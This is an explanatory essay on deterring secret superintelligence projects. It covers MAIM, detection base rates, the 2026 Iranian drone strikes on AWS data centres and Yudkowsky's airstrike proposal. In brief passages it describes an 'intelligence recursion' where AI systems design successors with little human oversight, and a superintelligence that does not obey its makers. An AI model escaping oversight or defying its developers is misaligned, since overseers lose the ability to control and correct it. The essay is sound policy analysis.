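MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, defines deterrence as attaching drawbacks to an action to make it less attractive. Deterrence by denial means convincing a government that its project would fail, perhaps because it could not get enough chips or because a rival would wreck the training run. Deterrence by punishment means convincing it that success would not be worth the punishment that followed.

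A simple model shows how much depends on willingness to act. Suppose a government would gain G if its secret project succeeded and lose C if others caught and punished it first. If q is the chance of being caught and punished, the project is a bad bet when

q × C > (1 − q) × G.

The chance q is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that anyone responds. With a 60% chance of detection and a 30% chance of a response, q is 18%, so the penalty would have to be more than 4.6 times the prize. Raising the chance of detection to 90% would lower the required penalty to 2.7 times the prize. If the chance of a response also rose to 90%, a penalty of about a quarter of the prize would be enough.

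A government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent dominance might think the prize larger than any penalty. Only denial would then deter it.

Governments would normally try milder measures first. Scher and colleagues list diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, followed by action to disrupt the project. Sanctions take months or years to hurt a country, but a country that already has its chips could finish a training run in weeks, so sanctions are more useful as a threat made in advance.

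Sabotage is faster, and hackers or agents could degrade a training run or disable equipment without revealing who sent them, which makes retaliation less likely. But sabotage won't deter a victim who mistakes it for an accident, so an attacker that wants to deter the next attempt has to give up some secrecy. An air strike would not be mistaken for an accident, but it is an act of war.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

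*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, argues that states would deter one another even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper calls this kind of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

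They reason that a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state whether or not it obeyed its makers. If it obeyed, the rival could dominate everyone else, and if it didn't, the disaster would affect everyone. Threatened states would therefore sabotage the project, and because every government could foresee this, none would try to build superintelligence alone. Oscar Delaney's review for IAPS, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes the threatened actions as cyberattacks on foreign data centres and strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that leading AI needs.

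The argument needs four premises:

1. States would see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival.
2. They would learn of the attempt in time.
3. They could stop it, or delay it for long enough to matter, at a cost they would accept.
4. The rival would expect all this and give up instead of hiding its project or fighting back.

MAIM appeals to anyone who doubts that governments would sign MIRI's treaty, because it relies on each state's self-interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM would also slow both sides rather than speed them up as a race does.

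But MAIM would leave every country's clusters in place. The draft treaty makes any unregistered cluster above 16 H100e a violation, whatever it is computing. Under MAIM alone, a large cluster is legal and ordinary, so a rival would have to find out what its owner was doing with it.

### Red lines and warning

Deterrence needs a red line, an act that the other side knows will bring a response. A nuclear attack is a fairly clear one, because nobody could overlook it. AI systems improve gradually, and a training run that will produce something dangerous may look much like the previous one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney make this lack of a clear red line one of their main objections to MAIM. A state that waits until it is sure may act too late, but if it acts early, it may attack ordinary commercial research.

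Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They think suitable stabilising measures could turn the urge to sabotage a rival into workable deterrence. They are especially worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight. They say even a country's allies would have good reason to be alarmed if it began one, because the allies would also suffer if nobody could control the result.

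That would make a better red line than superintelligence itself, because a developer does it before the dangerous system exists. The line would still be hard to draw. Engineers already use AI systems for part of their research, and they could hand over a little more each month without ever starting anything an outsider would recognise as a recursion. Satellite images can't show how much a company's staff supervise its software, so a rival would need informers or access to the company's computers.

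Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also doubt that governments would have the foresight to consider such aggressive measures in time. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree because they expect national security officials to understand what is at stake. They may be right about the officials, but political leaders decide whether to attack another country, and they have to weigh an attack against trade, elections and the risk of war.

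Abecassis accepts much of the reasoning behind MAIM but concludes that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clear red line and a threat that the other side believes. He says any such scheme assumes that outsiders can watch for and interrupt some level of AI progress, and that interrupting it will prevent smarter-than-human AI. (MIRI published his essay in a series that presents only the named author's views.)

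A limit on training compute would satisfy the first part of this assumption better than a line at superintelligence, because inspectors can measure compute. But it might not satisfy the second part for long, since training methods keep improving. Lowering the limit to keep up would put more harmless work under suspicion and make a threat to bomb violators less credible.

### Why most alarms would be false

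Suppose intelligence agencies screen 10,000 buildings that could each hold a forbidden cluster, and ten of them do. Their test flags 95% of the real projects and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent sites. That false alarm rate is not especially pessimistic, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mislabelled about 3% of non-training jobs as training.

The test would flag 9.5 of the ten real projects on average, along with about 500 of the 9,990 innocent sites. The chance that a flagged building really holds a project is therefore

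9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 499.5) ≈ 1.9%.

A government that bombed every flagged site would hit about fifty sites with no secret project for each site that had one. The table shows what happens if the government waits for several independent, equally accurate tests to give the same result.

| Positive results required | Real projects flagged, out of 10 | Innocent sites flagged, out of 9,990 | Chance that a flagged site is a real project |
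|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| 2 | 9.0 | 25 | 27% |
| 3 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 87% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 0.06 | 99% |

If governments attacked after three positive results, about one strike in eight would still hit an innocent site. Requiring a fourth positive result would almost remove that danger, but nearly two of the ten real projects would escape because at least one test would fail to detect them.

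Real tests are also less independent than these. A hospital with a large cooling system probably uses a lot of electricity too, so analysts could mistake it for a chip cluster in both satellite images and power records. Documents from an informer or a visit by inspectors would add more information than another heat measurement.

Four two-week checks would take eight weeks if agencies did them one after another, but 10,000 H100s pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days.

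How sure a government should be before it attacks depends on what each mistake would cost. If attacking an innocent site does harm C, and leaving a real project alone does harm L, attacking makes sense only when the probability of guilt is above

C ÷ (C + L).

If bombing an innocent site is as bad as leaving a secret project alone, the threshold for a strike is 50%. If leaving the project alone is a hundred times worse, the threshold falls to about 1%, which is lower than the 1.9% chance that a site is hiding a project after a single positive test. Leaders who believed that a secret project could kill everyone might therefore bomb a site that was almost certainly innocent, if they thought they had no time for another check. Inspections at short notice would make this much less likely, because they could settle most cases with far less harm than a strike.

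### What happened when Iran struck Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, a day after war began in the region, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the companies with the largest computing networks.

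Amazon's cloud division, AWS, groups its data centres into zones so that if one zone fails, others can take over. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The drones disabled two of the three Emirati zones, and several banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruption. Data centre security is meant to keep out intruders rather than missiles. Water used to fight fires caused some of the damage.

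Another site in Bahrain was damaged in April. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS told customers in mid-September that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the company said the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what its services could withstand. At the end of October, nearly eight months after the first strikes, Amazon had still not restored service in Bahrain or parts of the UAE, and planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

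Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did, because they could use backups or copy their data and carry on in other regions. A company with clusters in several countries could also resume training elsewhere after an attack. A secret project with only one cluster would have to replace its chips first, though it might keep a copy of its unfinished model and continue from there.

The attack is evidence that data centres are vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence that governments would bomb one to stop AI development. Iran was already at war, and its Revolutionary Guard said it struck Amazon for supporting the American military.

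The case is also discouraging for deterrence by punishment. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that insurance costs rose sharply but work generally continued on more than $100 billion of AI construction projects in the Gulf. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments and firms that gave money, land or energy to AI companies he accused of aiding attacks on Iran. The threats had not stopped construction by then, although one consultant said the region's prospects had become much less certain.

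Owners have instead begun to make their sites harder to find and hit. Oracle said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that it was reluctant to disclose where all its Gulf data centres were. The UAE is considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, putting data centres underground.

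These precautions would make a treaty harder to enforce, even though they aren't meant to evade one. Once many companies keep their data centres' locations secret for fear of drones, an undisclosed data centre is weaker evidence of cheating. Defences against a hostile neighbour would also protect a forbidden project from governments trying to stop it.

### The risk of war

If developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that this would be dangerously unstable. A government that had to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing might wait too long, or start a war over a project it had misunderstood.

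Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several ways to reduce this danger. States would tell each other in advance how their responses would escalate, build AI data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. These measures should help with projects that governments acknowledge. The people running a secret project would have no reason to adopt them, and might prefer a site near civilians because an attacker would hesitate to strike it.

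Who owns the project matters at least as much. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed their nuclear sites, but the two countries that lead in AI both do. Either might attack a small state's secret cluster, but it would have to consider nuclear retaliation before attacking the other's. The threat of attack is therefore least believable between these two governments, which MIRI's plan most needs to restrain.

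Barnett accepts that leaders might be unwilling to commit to using force, but argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably be frightened enough to stop anyone else's. This is plausible for leaders who share MIRI's fears. But some governments might join a treaty to hold back a rival or to keep their access to chips, and they would have less reason to risk a war to enforce it.

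Barnett also warns that a direct war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy about AI impossible and could increase the pressure to develop more powerful systems. A strike on a secret cluster to enforce the treaty might therefore end the treaty. If chip factories kept running, the country that lost the cluster could also soon replace it.

### Yudkowsky's call for air strikes

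In a 2023 *TIME* article, Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium on leading AI development. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium, member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He thought governments should fear a war between countries less than a violation of the moratorium.

Yudkowsky wanted governments to agree on a common rule, apply it to themselves, and use force against outsiders as a last resort. People sometimes describe his proposal as a call to bomb data centres, which leaves out the agreement. MIRI's later draft treaty puts inspections and milder penalties before force.

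His proposal differs from MAIM mainly in its view of the danger. Under MAIM, each state decides for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable, and much of its motive is fear of being dominated. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill its builders too, so it doesn't matter to him which country builds it. Under a shared rule, potential violators would also know more clearly what is forbidden, and inspectors could investigate before anyone attacked.

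Both proposals rely on leaders fearing superintelligence more than war. That fear would make their threats to punish or attack a secret project more believable, but it would also lead them to accept weaker proof that one exists, and most first alarms would be false.

### Political will at the end of 2026

The heads of the largest AI companies were among those calling for restraint in 2026. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", but neither can bind a government. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) describes the essay's three steps: outside evaluators working within AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of development, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the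 first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to AP's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). A few days earlier he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

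After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A working channel could reduce the danger of false alarms, because either government could ask about suspicious activity before acting on it. It would not give either side the right to inspect the other's data centres.

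None of these initiatives commits a government to a limit on compute. The American rule of November 2026 limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad, but it does not restrict American developers. Sacks's opposition to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP later that month suggests that even a proposal much weaker than MIRI's ban would meet resistance in Washington.

Frightened leaders could still change their minds, but growing public dependence on AI would make it politically riskier for any leader to propose a halt. No government has yet told the others how large a training run would have to be for that government to respond with force.
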